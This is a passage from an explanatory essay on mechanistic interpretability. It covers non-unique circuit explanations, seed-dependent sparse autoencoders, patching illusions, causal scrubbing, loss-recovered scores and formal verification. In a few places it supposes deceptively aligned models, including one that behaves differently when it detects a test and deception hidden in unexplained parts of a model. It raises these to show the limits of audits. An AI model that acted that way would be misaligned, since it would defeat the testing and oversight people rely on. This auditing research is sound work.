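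They also worked in the opposite direction, starting with two candidate programs and looking for parts of the network that might carry out their steps. A part counted only if changing its activations always affected the output in the same way as changing the corresponding step in the program. Both programs met this test, with a total of 159 ways to map them onto the network.

These totals exaggerate the disagreement somewhat. Méloux and colleagues count two explanations as incompatible even if they describe the same program in different neurons, and many of the 85 subnetworks probably overlap. They also allow only logical steps that are on or off, which rules out "$h_1$ counts the active inputs", a better description of $h_1$ than either "or" or "and". Still, two different programs passed a strict causal test on the same network, which is hard to attribute to the counting rules.

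It is unclear how far this extends to large models. When Méloux and colleagues widened the hidden layers from two neurons to five, the median number of explanations found by the subnetwork method rose from 38 to 910,000. But training a network on several functions at once reduced the number, at least up to four functions, presumably because it left less spare capacity. A language model has far more neurons but must also compute far more functions. The researchers argue that anyone who thinks the problem disappears in larger models needs to show why.

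One response is that an explanation need not be unique as long as it lets us predict and control the model. Physicists, for example, use two formulations of classical mechanics that posit different basic quantities but make identical predictions. By contrast, *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Ayonrinde and Jaburi, 2025) holds that the steps a network actually takes contain an explanation of its behaviour, which interpretability researchers should try to extract. On this view, a faithful explanation must match the network's intermediate activations as well as its outputs. This is a sensible standard, and it would tell apart the two programs in the table. But as *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* points out, someone who believes in one true explanation still needs evidence that distinguishes it from the alternatives.

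The pragmatic answer may be enough for an engineer who wants to fix a fault. It is less satisfactory for an auditor worried about deceptive alignment, who already knows that the model behaves well and wants to know why.

### Dictionaries that depend on the random seed

SAEs face a version of the same problem. A number called the seed determines the random weights from which an SAE starts training. If a model had one correct list of features, and SAEs found it, every seed should lead to the same list.

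Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, trained pairs of SAEs on the same model, with the same text in the same order, changing only the random seed. They matched the features of the two SAEs one to one, once by encoder weights and once by decoder weights, making the pairs as similar as possible overall. A feature counted as shared if it had the same partner both times, with a cosine similarity of at least 0.7 (1 means identical directions and 0 means directions at right angles). In SAEs with about 131,000 features, trained on Llama 3 8B, only 30 per cent were shared. The figure was 42 per cent for smaller SAEs trained on a small Pythia model. When they trained nine of these smaller SAEs, about 35 per cent of the features in a typical one appeared in none of the other eight.

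The unshared features had lower interpretability scores on average, but some scored well, including one for abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases. Such a feature could appear in one SAE and have no counterpart in another trained with a different seed. This is a problem for enumerative safety, because an auditor who finds no feature for some dangerous behaviour can't tell whether the model lacks it or whether another seed would have revealed it.

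The result depends partly on the type of SAE. Paulo and Belrose mostly used one that keeps a fixed number of the strongest features for each input. An older type, which penalises the total strength of the features, was more stable, and earlier studies of small SAEs of that type on GPT-2 had found more than 90 per cent of features in common. Longer training also increased the overlap. But larger dictionaries, which a complete list of features would require, overlapped less.

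Low overlap doesn't prove that either dictionary is false. One SAE might have a feature for birds where another has separate features for owls and parrots, and both would be reasonable ways to divide up the same activations. Paulo and Belrose regard SAE features as a useful decomposition rather than a list of what the model "truly" uses. If they are right, the claim that "the model has 30 million features" partly describes the SAE.

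### A patch that works for the wrong reason

Researchers who want causal evidence often use activation patching, in which they swap an activation from one run of a model into another. Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023) give an example in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* Researchers run a model on "The Eiffel Tower is in" and save one component's activation. They then run the model on "The Colosseum is in", replacing that component's activation with the saved one. If the model now answers "Paris" instead of "Rome", the component probably helps it recall where landmarks are.

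Because features may be directions across many neurons, researchers also patch a single direction and leave the rest of the activation alone. If $a$ is the saved activation, $b$ the one in the current run and $v$ a direction of length 1, the patched activation is

$b + (v \cdot a - v \cdot b)\,v$

Makelov and colleagues showed that such a patch can succeed even though the network doesn't normally use the direction. A tiny network from their paper makes this easy to check. It has three hidden neurons and simply copies its input $x$ to its output:

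$(h_1, h_2, h_3) = (x, 0, x), \qquad \text{output} = 0h_1 + 2h_2 + 1h_3$

Only $h_3$ contributes to the output. The neuron $h_1$ varies with the input but has no effect on the output. The neuron $h_2$ could affect the output but is always zero, so it is dormant.

Suppose we patch the direction halfway between $h_1$ and $h_2$, which is $(1, 1, 0)/\sqrt{2}$, from a run with input 5 into a run with input 1. The hidden neurons change from (1, 0, 1) to (3, 2, 1), and the output becomes 0 + 4 + 1 = 5. We would expect this output if the direction carried the value of the input, and the same patch gives the expected output for any pair of inputs. But the patch used the variation in $h_1$ to switch on $h_2$, creating a route to the output that is never active in an ordinary run.

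The researchers reported the same effect in GPT-2 small, on the indirect object identification task. They located a direction that seemed to encode the position of a name, but it was in a layer that contributes very little to the circuit Wang and colleagues had found. They considered this kind of illusion likely to be common. In a successful case, they found a direction for the same information in another part of the model and confirmed it with further experiments on the circuit.

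Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024), some of whom had developed the method for finding such directions, argued in *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments* that the test for an illusion is faulty. The test removes the part of a direction that cannot affect the output, patches only what remains, and counts the direction as illusory if the patch then has much less effect. But $h_3$ would fail this test, even though everyone agrees it is the right answer in the tiny network. The part of its direction that remains is (0, 0.4, 0.2), and patching that part from 5 into 1 gives an output of only 1.8.

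The same calculation for the misleading direction gives 2.6, so the test rates the true direction as the more illusory of the two. Wu and colleagues add that the code Makelov's team used rescales the remaining part to length 1, and they say this makes the problem worse. Working it through for this network, however, gives an output of 5 for both directions. The rescaled test clears both and the unscaled test condemns both, so neither version can tell them apart here. (That doesn't show it fails in GPT-2, where a layer's output has many dimensions instead of one.)

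Wu and colleagues also questioned the evidence from GPT-2. In the layers where Makelov's team reported illusions, patching a single direction produced the predicted answer at most 4.2 per cent of the time, although the model does the task correctly more than 90 per cent of the time. Makelov's team had relied on how far the patch moved the model's scores for the two names, which can shift without changing the answer. Wu and colleagues regard the 4.2 per cent result as a failure to find any relevant structure, not as an illusion.

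Their criticisms of the test and the evidence seem strong, but they don't remove the original problem. They prefer to call a direction like $(1, 1, 0)/\sqrt{2}$ a fact about the network's geometry, and it works well for someone who only wants to control the output. But an auditor usually wants to know how the network computes its output when nobody is interfering, and the direction is the wrong answer to that question.

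She can't settle the matter by checking whether the patched activations look natural, because patching $h_3$, the right neuron, also gives activations that no input produces, (1, 0, 5). Removing each neuron separately in an ordinary run does work here, since the output changes only when $h_3$ is removed. But this requires knowing that the neurons are the right parts to remove, and in a real model with superposition they often aren't. The successful case in GPT-2 benefited from earlier work that had mapped the circuit by hand.

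### Controls for a safety claim

Suppose an auditor finds a feature that seems to be active whenever a model is about to mislead someone, and wants to use it as an alarm. If she based her description of the feature on chat transcripts, the feature may respond to something else when the model is writing code, and its inactivity there wouldn't be evidence that the model is being honest. She should use the description to predict the feature's activations on data from a different source before looking at them. Bolukbasi and colleagues recommend testing on multiple datasets for the same reason. But she can't do this for situations she hasn't thought of, and a deceptive model might misbehave only in one of those.

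An auditor who has searched an SAE's features and found nothing alarming needs a random baseline. An SAE trained on a random network would presumably contain no feature for planning a deception either, and its features might get similar interpretability scores. Beating that baseline would show that the auditor's SAE has captured something the model learned. The auditor would still need to run the search on models known to be deceptive to find out whether it can detect deception.

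Testing rival explanations calls for interventions for which they predict different results. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* gives an example with two internal nodes that each copy the input, where the output is 1 if either node is 1. Removing either node leaves the output unchanged, so "only the first node matters" and "only the second node matters" fit equally well. They are also equally simple, so a preference for simpler explanations doesn't help. But forcing the first node to 1 while the input is 0 changes the output to 1, which refutes the claim that only the second node matters. Doing the same with the second node refutes the other claim and shows that both nodes matter.

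In a large model, nobody knows in advance which interventions will distinguish between the candidate explanations, and an intervention may itself activate a normally dormant pathway, as in the patching example. But an auditor may not need to know which explanation is true. If every explanation that survives her tests implies that the model's refusals don't depend on whether it is being watched, she can rely on that conclusion, provided that the candidates she tested include the true one.

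## How much of a model an explanation covers

An explanation can be better than every alternative and still describe only a small part of what a model does. Researchers therefore want an explanation to be both faithful and complete. Faithfulness is how closely it matches the computation the network performs, and completeness is how much of what affects the behaviour it covers.

An explanation can be faithful without being complete, or the reverse. Suppose a bank's network approves loans for people with high incomes, and also for anyone whose postcode is on a list it has memorised. "It checks whether income is above a threshold" describes the first mechanism faithfully but omits the second. Conversely, someone could explain a transformer that adds numbers using cosines as if it did ordinary school arithmetic, and assign every part a role in that procedure. The explanation would cover every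 part and predict every answer correctly, but it would be wrong about what the parts do.

*Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust* (Miller, Chughtai and Saunders, 2024) points out that the whole network is trivially a faithful and complete account of itself, so a useful explanation must also be simple. The paper adds that circuit researchers usually measure faithfulness by how much of the model's performance remains when only the circuit is left working. This test is narrower than the definition above, because a circuit can pass it even if researchers have misdescribed what its parts do.

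### Swapping activations that should not matter

*Causal Scrubbing* (2022), from the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, sets out a stricter test that also checks the description. Redwood wanted a single procedure that would work for almost any mechanistic hypothesis.

Take a network that reads three numbers and answers yes or no. A researcher thinks that part A checks whether the first number is above 3, that part B checks whether the second is above 3, and that the network answers yes if either is. She thinks a third part, C, is irrelevant. The test goes roughly like this:

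1. Pick an input at random, say (5, 6, 7), for which the network answers yes.
2. Pick another input that should give the same answer if she is right, say (8, 0, 4). Here the first number is above 3 and the second isn't.
3. Replace A's activation with its activation on any input whose first number is above 3, such as (4, 1, 9). Replace B's with its activation on any input whose second number is not above 3, such as (2, 3, 5).
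4. Replace C's activation with its activation on a random input.
5. Compute the network's answer from these substitutes. Repeat for many inputs and compare the average performance with the normal network's.

If she is right, the answer will still be yes. But suppose A actually checks whether the first number is above 4. On (4, 1, 9), that check fails, B's check fails too, and the network answers no. Removing A would have shown that A matters, but not that she had the threshold wrong. The full procedure continues back to the input, so it also swaps the second and third numbers on their way into A.

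Redwood Research first tested its own earlier explanation of a small transformer that checks whether the brackets in a sequence balance. It scored the explanation on a scale where 0 per cent is the loss when the labels are shuffled and 100 per cent is the normal model's loss. The claim that three attention heads pass the important information to the output scored 93 per cent. The score fell to 88 per cent when the team added an account of how two of those heads get their information, and to 84 per cent when it instead added one for the third head. All the claims together scored 72 per cent, and the team concluded that the explanation was subtly wrong in several ways.

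Even the score of 72 per cent is less impressive than it seems. The team later acknowledged that the scrubbed model's loss was 1.22, whereas a program that ignored the brackets and always gave a 26 per cent chance that they balanced would have a loss of only 0.573. On the same scale, that program would score about 87 per cent. The researchers still thought the explanation meaningful, because the model is extremely confident and so each mistake adds a lot to its loss. They expected the scrubbed model to beat the constant guess easily if its confidence were recalibrated. That is plausible, but it means that 72 per cent is not the share of the mechanism that the team had understood.

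The second test concerned induction heads, which Anthropic researchers had described earlier. An induction head looks for an earlier occurrence of the current token and predicts whatever followed it, so after "Harry Potter" has appeared once, a second "Harry" leads it to predict "Potter". In a two-layer model, the simple version of this explanation recovered 35 per cent of performance. The team raised that to 86 per cent by allowing the head to match three tokens in a row, allowing information to flow along extra paths and treating three earlier heads as special cases. Part of the gain came from weakening the hypothesis, since each path it allows leaves fewer places where a swap can lower performance.

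Buck Shlegeris, one of the researchers, later wrote that the project's core contribution was its negative results, and that they led Redwood Research to abandon interpretability a few months afterwards. He doubts that anyone will produce very faithful explanations of anything beyond toy models. Another researcher replied that people had used the method on small models with reasonable success. When he tested the explanation of modular addition this way, it held up quite well.

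Passing the test doesn't prove that an explanation is right. If two features always occur together in the data, the procedure can't distinguish a detector of one from a detector of the other. *Practical Pitfalls of Causal Scrubbing* (2023) describes another failure, in which the swaps lower the loss on some inputs and raise it on others. Suppose a model has a loss of 1 on one input and 3 on another, and scrubbing reverses the two. The average is still 2, so the explanation scores 100 per cent although the model now behaves differently on both inputs. Comparing the outputs for each input would catch this. Redwood Research also suggested letting an adversary add details to a hypothesis wherever they would lower its score most, so that researchers couldn't pass the test by leaving out an important mechanism.

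### Why 90 per cent can miss what matters

A common score for explanations of language models is the share of loss recovered. A model's loss is the average of $-\log p$, where $p$ is the probability it gave to the token that actually came next, so a lower loss is better. The score is

$R = \dfrac{L_{abl} - L_{expl}}{L_{abl} - L_{model}}$

$L_{model}$ is the normal model's loss, $L_{abl}$ is the loss after researchers ablate the part they are studying, and $L_{expl}$ is the loss when they replace that part with their explanation. If these are 3.0, 6.0 and 3.3, ablation raises the loss by 3.0 and the explanation recovers 2.7 of that, or 90 per cent.

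Now suppose the explanation also misses a behaviour that a certain phrase triggers once in a million inputs, and that this raises the loss on those inputs by 20, an enormous error. The average loss rises by only 0.00002, and the score falls from 90 to 89.9993 per cent. A test on 100,000 inputs would have about a 90 per cent chance of not including the phrase. Even an explanation that recovered 99.9 per cent of the loss would leave a gap of 0.003, enough to hide 150 such behaviours.

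The choice of baseline makes high scores even easier to reach. *How useful is mechanistic interpretability?* (Greenblatt, Nanda and colleagues, 2023) includes a debate about how much of a model's performance an explanation needs to recover. The sceptics, including Shlegeris, pointed out that GPT-2 small achieves most of GPT-4's improvement in loss over a model with its components ablated. Most of that improvement comes from learning things like basic syntax, which even a weak model can do. An explanation of GPT-4 could therefore recover most of the improvement without covering anything that makes GPT-4 more capable, or more dangerous, than GPT-2. One participant roughly estimated, but wanted to double-check, that recovering less than 98 per cent would reduce GPT-4 to the level of GPT-3.5.

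Nanda found this compelling but doubted that researchers need to explain 99 per cent. He argued that GPT-4 gets certain crucial things right that GPT-3.5 gets wrong, rather than being slightly better everywhere, and that researchers could study those things directly. He was much more pessimistic about enumerative safety, the hope of ruling out dangerous features by listing every feature. He thought this would need something like 99.9 per cent.

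The scores they discussed for single components were far lower. Participants guessed that replacing an induction head with code that does strict induction would recover perhaps 10 to 20 per cent of the head's contribution. Nanda's best example was a head in GPT-2 small that does copy suppression, which lowers the model's score for a word the model is about to repeat from earlier in the text. Restricting the head to copy suppression recovered 77 per cent, but a more specific account of what triggers the suppression recovered only 30 to 40 per cent.

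Nanda suggested that some of the missing performance might come from ablations that push a network into states it doesn't normally enter. His opponents saw no reason to blame the ablation rather than the explanation. An auditor needs to know which is right, because there is an undescribed mechanism to worry about only if the explanation is at fault.

### Circuit scores and the choice of ablation

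Experiments with circuits show that the method of ablation can substantially change a circuit's score. To test a circuit, researchers typically ablate everything outside it and measure how well the model still does the task. Miller and colleagues list six choices involved in this, such as whether to ablate whole components or only particular connections, and whether to replace an activation with zero, an average or its value on another input. No two of the seven earlier studies they compared had made all the same choices. They then varied the choices on circuits that other people had found, and concluded that the scores were highly sensitive to details that seemed insignificant.

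A circuit's score can depend on the value used to replace activations outside it. Suppose a component outside the circuit has an activation of 10 on every sentence in the test, and later parts of the network don't work without it. Replacing that activation with its average changes nothing, so the circuit gets a perfect score, but replacing it with zero breaks the model, and the same circuit gets a very poor score. Both scores are correct, because averaging tests whether the circuit contains the information that varies between these sentences, while zeroing tests whether the circuit can work without the other component.

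For the indirect-object circuit, researchers measure performance by the gap between the model's scores for the right and wrong names. If the gap is 4 in the full model and 3 when only the circuit is working, the circuit recovers 75 per cent. But some heads in GPT-2 small narrow this gap. Leaving them out widens it, perhaps to 5, for a score of 125 per cent. An incomplete circuit can therefore score higher than a complete one. Miller and colleagues also note that Wang's team specified this circuit as a set of connections but tested it by ablating whole heads, which is a looser test.

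A pruning result from Ramanujan and colleagues (2020) gives a more basic reason to distrust these scores. They took a large image classifier with random weights and, without training it, searched for a subset of weights to keep. The resulting subnetwork classified a standard set of photographs as accurately as a smaller network trained normally.

Casper asked whether the same thing might explain the indirect-object circuit. It seems unlikely to be the whole explanation. Ramanujan's team had much more freedom to fit a task, since they could keep or delete each of tens of millions of weights. Wang's team chose from 144 heads and the tokens at which each head mattered, and they also tested what the heads did individually. The worry is more serious for programs that search thousands of connections for the subset that scores best. A network with scrambled weights would provide a baseline here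 too.

### What sparse autoencoders fail to reconstruct

A sparse autoencoder also leaves something out. If $x$ is an activation vector and $\hat{x}$ is the SAE's reconstruction of it, the error is

$e = x - \hat{x}$

When an SAE accounts for 90 per cent of the variance in a model's activations, the typical error is still about a third as long as the activation itself, because variance depends on squared length ($\sqrt{0.1} \approx 0.32$). Someone who reads only the SAE's features will miss anything the model represents in that error.

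Researchers can judge how much this matters by running the model on $\hat{x}$ instead of $x$. When OpenAI did this with GPT-4 in 2024, using an SAE with 16 million features, the loss rose to about that of a model trained with a tenth of GPT-4's compute. By this measure, the missing part included much of what GPT-4 had gained from the last 90 per cent of its training compute. This is roughly the comparison that one of the sceptics had proposed in the 2023 debate, which was to convert an explanation's loss into the training compute needed to achieve it.

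An SAE's reconstruction error might be random noise, features that the SAE hasn't learned yet, or structure that an SAE can't represent. Wes Gurnee found in 2024 that replacing an activation in GPT-2 small with its reconstruction changed the model's predictions about two to four and a half times as much as moving it the same distance in a random direction. This suggested that the errors disproportionately affected information the model uses. But Daniel Lee and Stefan Heimersheim later compared the errors with more realistic random changes to the activations, and most of the difference disappeared.

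Joshua Engels, Logan Riggs and Max Tegmark (2024) tried to predict an SAE's error from the original activation. A simple linear formula predicted about half of the error vector and over 90 per cent of the variation in its length. Larger SAEs mostly had trouble with the same passages as smaller ones. The part of the error the formula could not predict seemed to contain fewer unlearned features, and SAEs trained on it did worse. These results suggest that training a larger SAE will not remove all of the error, although they don't show what the remaining error represents.

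The sceptics in the 2023 debate made a similar point about single neurons. Researchers had found a neuron that responds to French text, but it turned out to be one of several, and the sceptics doubted that they all did the same thing. Describing such a neuron as detecting French may leave out the part of its behaviour that makes it useful. Nanda, who had worked on the French neuron, agreed that it probably had a more nuanced role.

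### Attribution graphs

Anthropic's attribution graphs, published in 2025, show which part of a model's computation they leave unexplained. Each graph traces how Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small commercial model, produces its next token for a single prompt.

The researchers first build a replacement model. It keeps Claude's attention layers but replaces the MLP layers, which are blocks of ordinary neurons, with features. These features come from a relative of the SAE that is trained to predict each MLP layer's output. Its predictions are somewhat off on any given prompt, so the researchers add error nodes that supply the exact difference between the predicted and actual outputs, which makes the final result match Claude's. They then draw arrows showing how strongly each feature, input token or error node influences the features after it, and remove the unimportant ones.

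An error node shows where the features fail to account for the result and by how much, but not what the missing computation was. If a graph for a suspicious answer relies heavily on error nodes, an auditor at least knows that she has not found the cause. The graphs also take the attention patterns from the original run as given, so they can show that information moved from one word to another but not why the model attended to the first word.

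The researchers reported that the graphs gave them "satisfying insight" for about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and that even their successful case studies captured only a small fraction of the model's mechanisms. A success rate from a method's developers is unusually useful, but these researchers chose the prompts and judged for themselves which insights were satisfying. An auditor might therefore do better or worse on the prompts that worry her.

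A description can also leave out how the things it mentions are related. In its 2026 test of tools that read activations, Anthropic asked whether some feature of a prompt was driving a behaviour. The tools' output almost always described both the feature and the behaviour, which were usually visible in the transcript anyway, but almost never described a causal link between them. The AI agents using the tools had to infer that link from correlations scattered through thousands of tokens.

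### Training models to have smaller circuits

Another approach is to train a model that leaves less to explain. In November 2025, OpenAI researchers reported training transformers with most weights fixed at zero, so that each neuron had only a few connections. They pruned the models to isolate the circuits for simple tasks, such as closing a quotation in code with the same kind of mark that opened it. In that circuit, one early neuron detects quotation marks and another distinguishes single marks from double. An attention head later finds the opening mark and copies its type to the end of the text.

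At the same level of performance, these circuits were much smaller than those the team found in ordinary models. This is some evidence that the mechanisms in a language model are not irreducibly messy. However, the researchers chose the tasks, and they isolated the circuits by pruning for performance and replacing the parts they removed with averages. The objections of Ramanujan's and Miller's teams apply here too, though the circuits have so few connections that it is easier to check by hand what each part does.

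For a model of a given size, setting more weights to zero made it easier to interpret but less capable. Larger models improved this trade-off, but the team had not managed to keep models interpretable beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights, far fewer than commercial models have. Auditors also usually have to examine an ordinary dense model that someone else has already trained. The team's early results suggested that a sparse model could help explain an existing dense one, but someone would still need to measure how much of the dense model the sparse one had captured.

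### Would 99.9 per cent be enough?

In May 2025 Nanda argued that interpretability was unlikely to provide highly reliable safeguards, partly because researchers can't easily show that they haven't missed something. A commenter proposed a way around this: if researchers understood 99.9 per cent of a model, they could run only that part, leaving out any deception hidden in the other 0.1 per cent. The reduced model might still be good enough to automate research or oversee the original.

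This proposal is clever because it uses an incomplete explanation to make a system safer. Developers don't need to prove that the unexplained part of the model is harmless if they don't run it.

One of the people who had debated Nanda in 2023 replied to his post, accepting the idea in principle but saying that no existing explanation covered more than something like 20 to 50 per cent of the tiny part of a model it was meant to explain. The critic cited that debate and the causal-scrubbing results in support. The estimate fits the 10 to 20 per cent for strict induction and the 30 to 40 per cent for the detailed account of copy suppression, but it is too low for the bracket checker's 72 per cent or the revised induction hypothesis's 86 per cent. Those scores are on different scales, so the estimate is better taken as an experienced critic's impression than as a measurement.

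Another reply questioned what "understand" means, since someone could run a model on its SAE reconstructions alone and claim to understand everything she was running, even if the feature labels were wrong or incomplete. A feature labelled "French text" also has an exact strength, and the model might use the difference between 3.1 and 3.2 to carry information that the label doesn't mention. A stricter definition might rule this out, but the commenter still worried that 99.9 per cent of a model would include a very long tail of small rules, each sensible by itself, whose combined effect nobody could foresee.

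Current scores don't measure understanding in this stricter sense. Loss recovered measures how well a replacement performs, and a replacement can perform well even if people have misread some of its features. To carry out the proposal, researchers would need to check what every part of the reduced model does and how the parts interact, and the reduced model would still have to be capable enough to be worth running.

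## From explaining a circuit to verifying a model

Someone who had checked every part of a model would still have to work out what those parts can do together before she could promise that the model will never do some particular thing. Interpretability research mostly supports more modest claims. Suppose a bank uses a language model to answer customers' questions, and the model must not reveal account numbers. Its developers might make any of these claims:

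- This circuit copies account numbers from the bank's records into the model's replies.
- The model revealed a number last Tuesday because of this circuit.
- The model rarely reveals account numbers.
- The model never reveals an account number in reply to any message of up to 1,000 words.

Only the promise about every message counts as verification. Ablating the circuit on a range of messages can show what the circuit does, and rerunning Tuesday's conversation without it can show whether it caused that failure. Neither experiment rules out a second circuit that does the same thing, as the backup heads did in GPT-2 small. Ordinary testing can support the claim that failures are rare without anyone looking inside the model.

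### What a million clean tests show

Suppose the model fails on a fraction $p$ of customers' messages, and testers draw $n$ messages at random. The probability that they see no failures is

$(1-p)^n \approx e^{-pn}$

If $p$ were $3/n$, this would be $e^{-3}$, or about 5 per cent. So after $n$ tests without a failure, the testers can say with 95 per cent confidence that the failure rate is below about $3/n$. After a million clean tests, that limit is 3 in a million, which still allows about 3,000 failures in a billion uses. To lower the limit to one failure in a billion uses, they would need 3 billion clean tests.

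This calculation assumes that the test messages resemble those the model will receive in use, and that the testers recognise every failure. A customer trying to extract account numbers will send messages that random sampling would almost never produce. And if a model behaves differently when it detects a test, its failure rate in testing doesn't predict its failure rate in use. More tests of the same kind won't solve either problem.

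### How a verifier works

Formal verification uses proof instead of sampling. In the standard problem, a program called a verifier receives a network, a condition on the inputs and a description of unsafe outputs, and must determine whether any permitted input produces an unsafe output (Hadad, Katz and Bassan, 2026, *Formal Mechanistic Interpretability*).

A network with two neurons shows what makes this difficult:

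$y = \mathrm{ReLU}(x) - \mathrm{ReLU}(x-1), \qquad -2 \le x \le 2$

Suppose that any output above 1.5 is unsafe. The verifier can't try every $x$, because there are infinitely many, but it can calculate bounds on $y$. The first term lies between 0 and 2 and the second between 0 and 1, so $y$ must lie between −1 and 2. These bounds are correct, but they include values above 1.5, so they don't rule out an unsafe output. No $x$ actually produces either extreme. To get 2, for example, $x$ would have to be 2 in the first term and at most 1 in the second.

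Looking at the terms together gives the exact range. When $x$ is below 0, both terms are zero, so $y = 0$. Between 0 and 1, only the first is active, so $y = x$. Above 1, both are active, so $y = x - (x-1) = 1$. The output therefore stays between 0 and 1, so the network is safe.

The leading verifiers automate this reasoning. They write the limits on each neuron as simple formulas in the input, so terms can cancel. If the limits are still too loose, the verifiers split the problem into cases, such as one where a particular ReLU is active and one where it isn't. Two ReLUs gave three cases here, but 300 could give as many as $2^{300}$, or about $10^{90}$. Tight limits let a verifier dismiss most cases in large groups, though not on every network.

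There is a theoretical reason to expect every verifier to be slow on some networks. One standard benchmark converts logic puzzles into networks with a single hidden layer, each of which has an unsafe input exactly when its puzzle has a solution. A verifier that was fast on every network would also solve all of these puzzles quickly, and computer scientists have searched for such a method for more than fifty years without finding one.

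### What verifiers can prove in 2026

Developers enter their verifiers in an annual competition. Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026), in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*, report that the winning tool, α,β-CROWN, solved 3,164 of the 3,373 problems in the main track within the time limits. It proved that 1,982 properties held and found counterexamples to the other 1,182. The main track had 24 sets of problems, up from 16 the year before (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025, *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)*).

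A success rate of 94 per cent doesn't mean that verification is nearly solved, because the contestants vote on the problems and have shrunk some of the networks to make them manageable. The size of the network and the scope of the proof both vary a lot:

| Network | Parameters | What a proof covers |
|---|---|---|
| Safety certificates for control systems | 1,000 to 4,000 | Every state in a bounded space of two to six dimensions |
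| Collision warnings for aircraft | 13,000 | Ranges of five numbers that describe the situation |
| Vision transformers | 68,000 to 76,000 | One photograph, with each pixel value changed by at most 1/255 |
| VGGNet-16, an image classifier | 138 million | One photograph, with small changes to between one and all 150,528 pixel values |

When a network has only a few inputs, a proof can cover everything it will encounter. For image classifiers, the proofs usually cover only tiny neighbourhoods around particular photographs. A language model's inputs are discrete, but there are far too many to check. A vocabulary of 50,000 tokens allows about $10^{4699}$ messages of 1,000 tokens.

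The transformers in the table have two or three layers, and their designers replaced one standard component with another that is easier to verify. None of the benchmarks Ladner and colleagues describe involves a language model generating text, although the developers of one competing tool, NeuralSAT, have begun work on verifying GPT-style models.

Verifiers can also be wrong. NeuralSAT returned 94 results that were incorrect or lacked a required counterexample, and even α,β-CROWN returned one. Many verifiers assume exact arithmetic, but computers round numbers when they run a network, so a result very close to the limit may not hold for the network in use. The organisers eventually want tools to produce proofs that other programs can check. Such proofs will matter more if AI systems write the verifiers. Two researchers built Vibecheck, which came second, in two months with Claude writing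 the code.

### Casper's argument from adversarial examples

Casper argued in 2023 that mechanistic explanations were unlikely to get researchers very far with verification. He noted that formal methods had not become a normal part of engineering practice, but his main reason was adversarial examples. With an unstated step filled in, the argument is:

1. To show that a model never does something, an explanation must hold for every input in the stated set.
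2. Tiny changes to an input, often too small for a person to see, regularly make networks behave in ways nobody expected.
3. Mechanistic explanations do not predict this behaviour.

A claim that a model "never" does something must hold for every input in a stated set, but that set can be small. A proof about aircraft collision warnings needs to cover only positions and speeds, not photographs that someone could alter. Users of a public chatbot choose its inputs, so the set needs to include hostile messages, which are the inputs that worry its developers most.

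Networks are fragile, though training can reduce this. Ladner and colleagues describe a classifier trained to be verifiable, which labelled 83.5 per cent of test images correctly. For 66.0 per cent of the images, α,β-CROWN proved that the label would stay correct under any change of up to 2/255 in the pixel values. A network of the same type, trained to withstand changes of up to 8/255, had an accuracy of 57.2 per cent and a proven share of 35.5 per cent. Ordinary classifiers are much more accurate on unaltered images from the same dataset, so training for the guarantee greatly reduces accuracy.

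An unexpected output also doesn't necessarily violate the property someone wants to prove. If a garbled message makes the bank's model reply in the wrong language, the model has malfunctioned but hasn't revealed an account number. Casper would need to show that small changes can cause the specific failure the proof is meant to rule out.

Hadad and colleagues tested whether explanations of small vision networks predict the effects of small changes. They used a common method to find circuits, removing one component at a time as long as the circuit's scores stayed close to the full network's on sampled images. Then they checked whether the scores stayed close across a whole neighbourhood of each image. Depending on the dataset, only 9.5 to 46.5 per cent of the circuits passed.

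This supports Casper's claim about explanations as researchers usually produce them. A circuit failed if its scores drifted by more than a fixed tolerance, so a failing circuit may still have given the same answer as the network. But when the team ran a verifier before each removal, to confirm that the circuit would stay close everywhere in the neighbourhood, every circuit passed. These circuits were only slightly larger. On one dataset, they averaged 19.2 components instead of 16.5, but each took about 50 minutes to find instead of a fraction of a second.

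Adversarial examples are therefore a strong objection to explanations that researchers have checked only on samples, but a weaker one to explanation in general. The same weights produce both the normal and the unexpected behaviour, so a complete account of those weights would cover both.

A circuit with this kind of guarantee could help to verify the model. If the circuit's score never exceeds 3, and the model's score is always within 0.5 of the circuit's, then the model's score never exceeds 3.5. But to establish the 0.5 bound, Hadad and colleagues had to run the verifier on the full network joined to a copy of the circuit, which is a bigger problem than verifying the network alone. Their method improves interpretability, but it doesn't make the model easier to verify, which is what the safety case requires.

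### Using an explanation to shorten a proof

In the two-neuron example, anyone who saw that the neurons form a ramp that levels off at 1 could have written down the true range immediately. In *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*, Gross, Agrawal and colleagues (2024) tried to use this kind of understanding on small transformers. They trained 151 one-layer transformers, each with a single attention head, to output the largest of four whole numbers from 0 to 63. They found that the head attends about 3.4 times as much to a number as to the whole number just below it, and copies whatever it attends to into the output.

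There are $64^4$ possible inputs, or about 16.8 million, so a computer can check them all. This gives the model's exact accuracy and requires no understanding of how it works, but the team found it feasible only for lists of up to four numbers. They wrote 102 proof strategies, nearly all of which use the explanation to avoid some of the checking. One relies on attention producing a weighted average, so if the model is right on certain simple lists, each with at most three different numbers, it must also be right on the lists that mix them. Shorter proofs also treat all the numbers well below the largest as a group.

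A proof that skips a calculation has to allow for the worst case in the part it skipped, so the guarantee gets weaker if an explanation leaves out something important. This makes a proof a much stricter test of an explanation than a typical ablation.

| Proof | Arithmetic operations | Guaranteed accuracy (average of 151 models) |
|---|---|---|
| Check every list | 140 trillion | 99.92% |
| Check only simple lists | 34 million | 95.31% |
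| Also group the small numbers | 2 million | 70.2% |
| The same, with cruder limits on sums | 2 million | 34.9% |

The last two rows differ because of the mistake in the two-neuron example. To find a lower bound for $f(x,y) + g(y,z)$, the cruder proof minimises each term separately, which lets $y have one value in $f$ and another in $g$. The better proof first averages $g$ over $z$ and moves that average into the first term. If $g$ depends mostly on $y$, little is left in the second term to cause an error.

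Gross and colleagues found that shorter proofs tended to rely on more understanding. Among proofs of the same length, models that fitted the explanation more closely also tended to get better guarantees. The guarantee can therefore serve as a score for the explanation that is hard to inflate by choosing favourable examples. *Evaluating Explanations* (2025) recommends using it to grade causal explanations produced by any method, and cites two follow-up papers that develop the approach.

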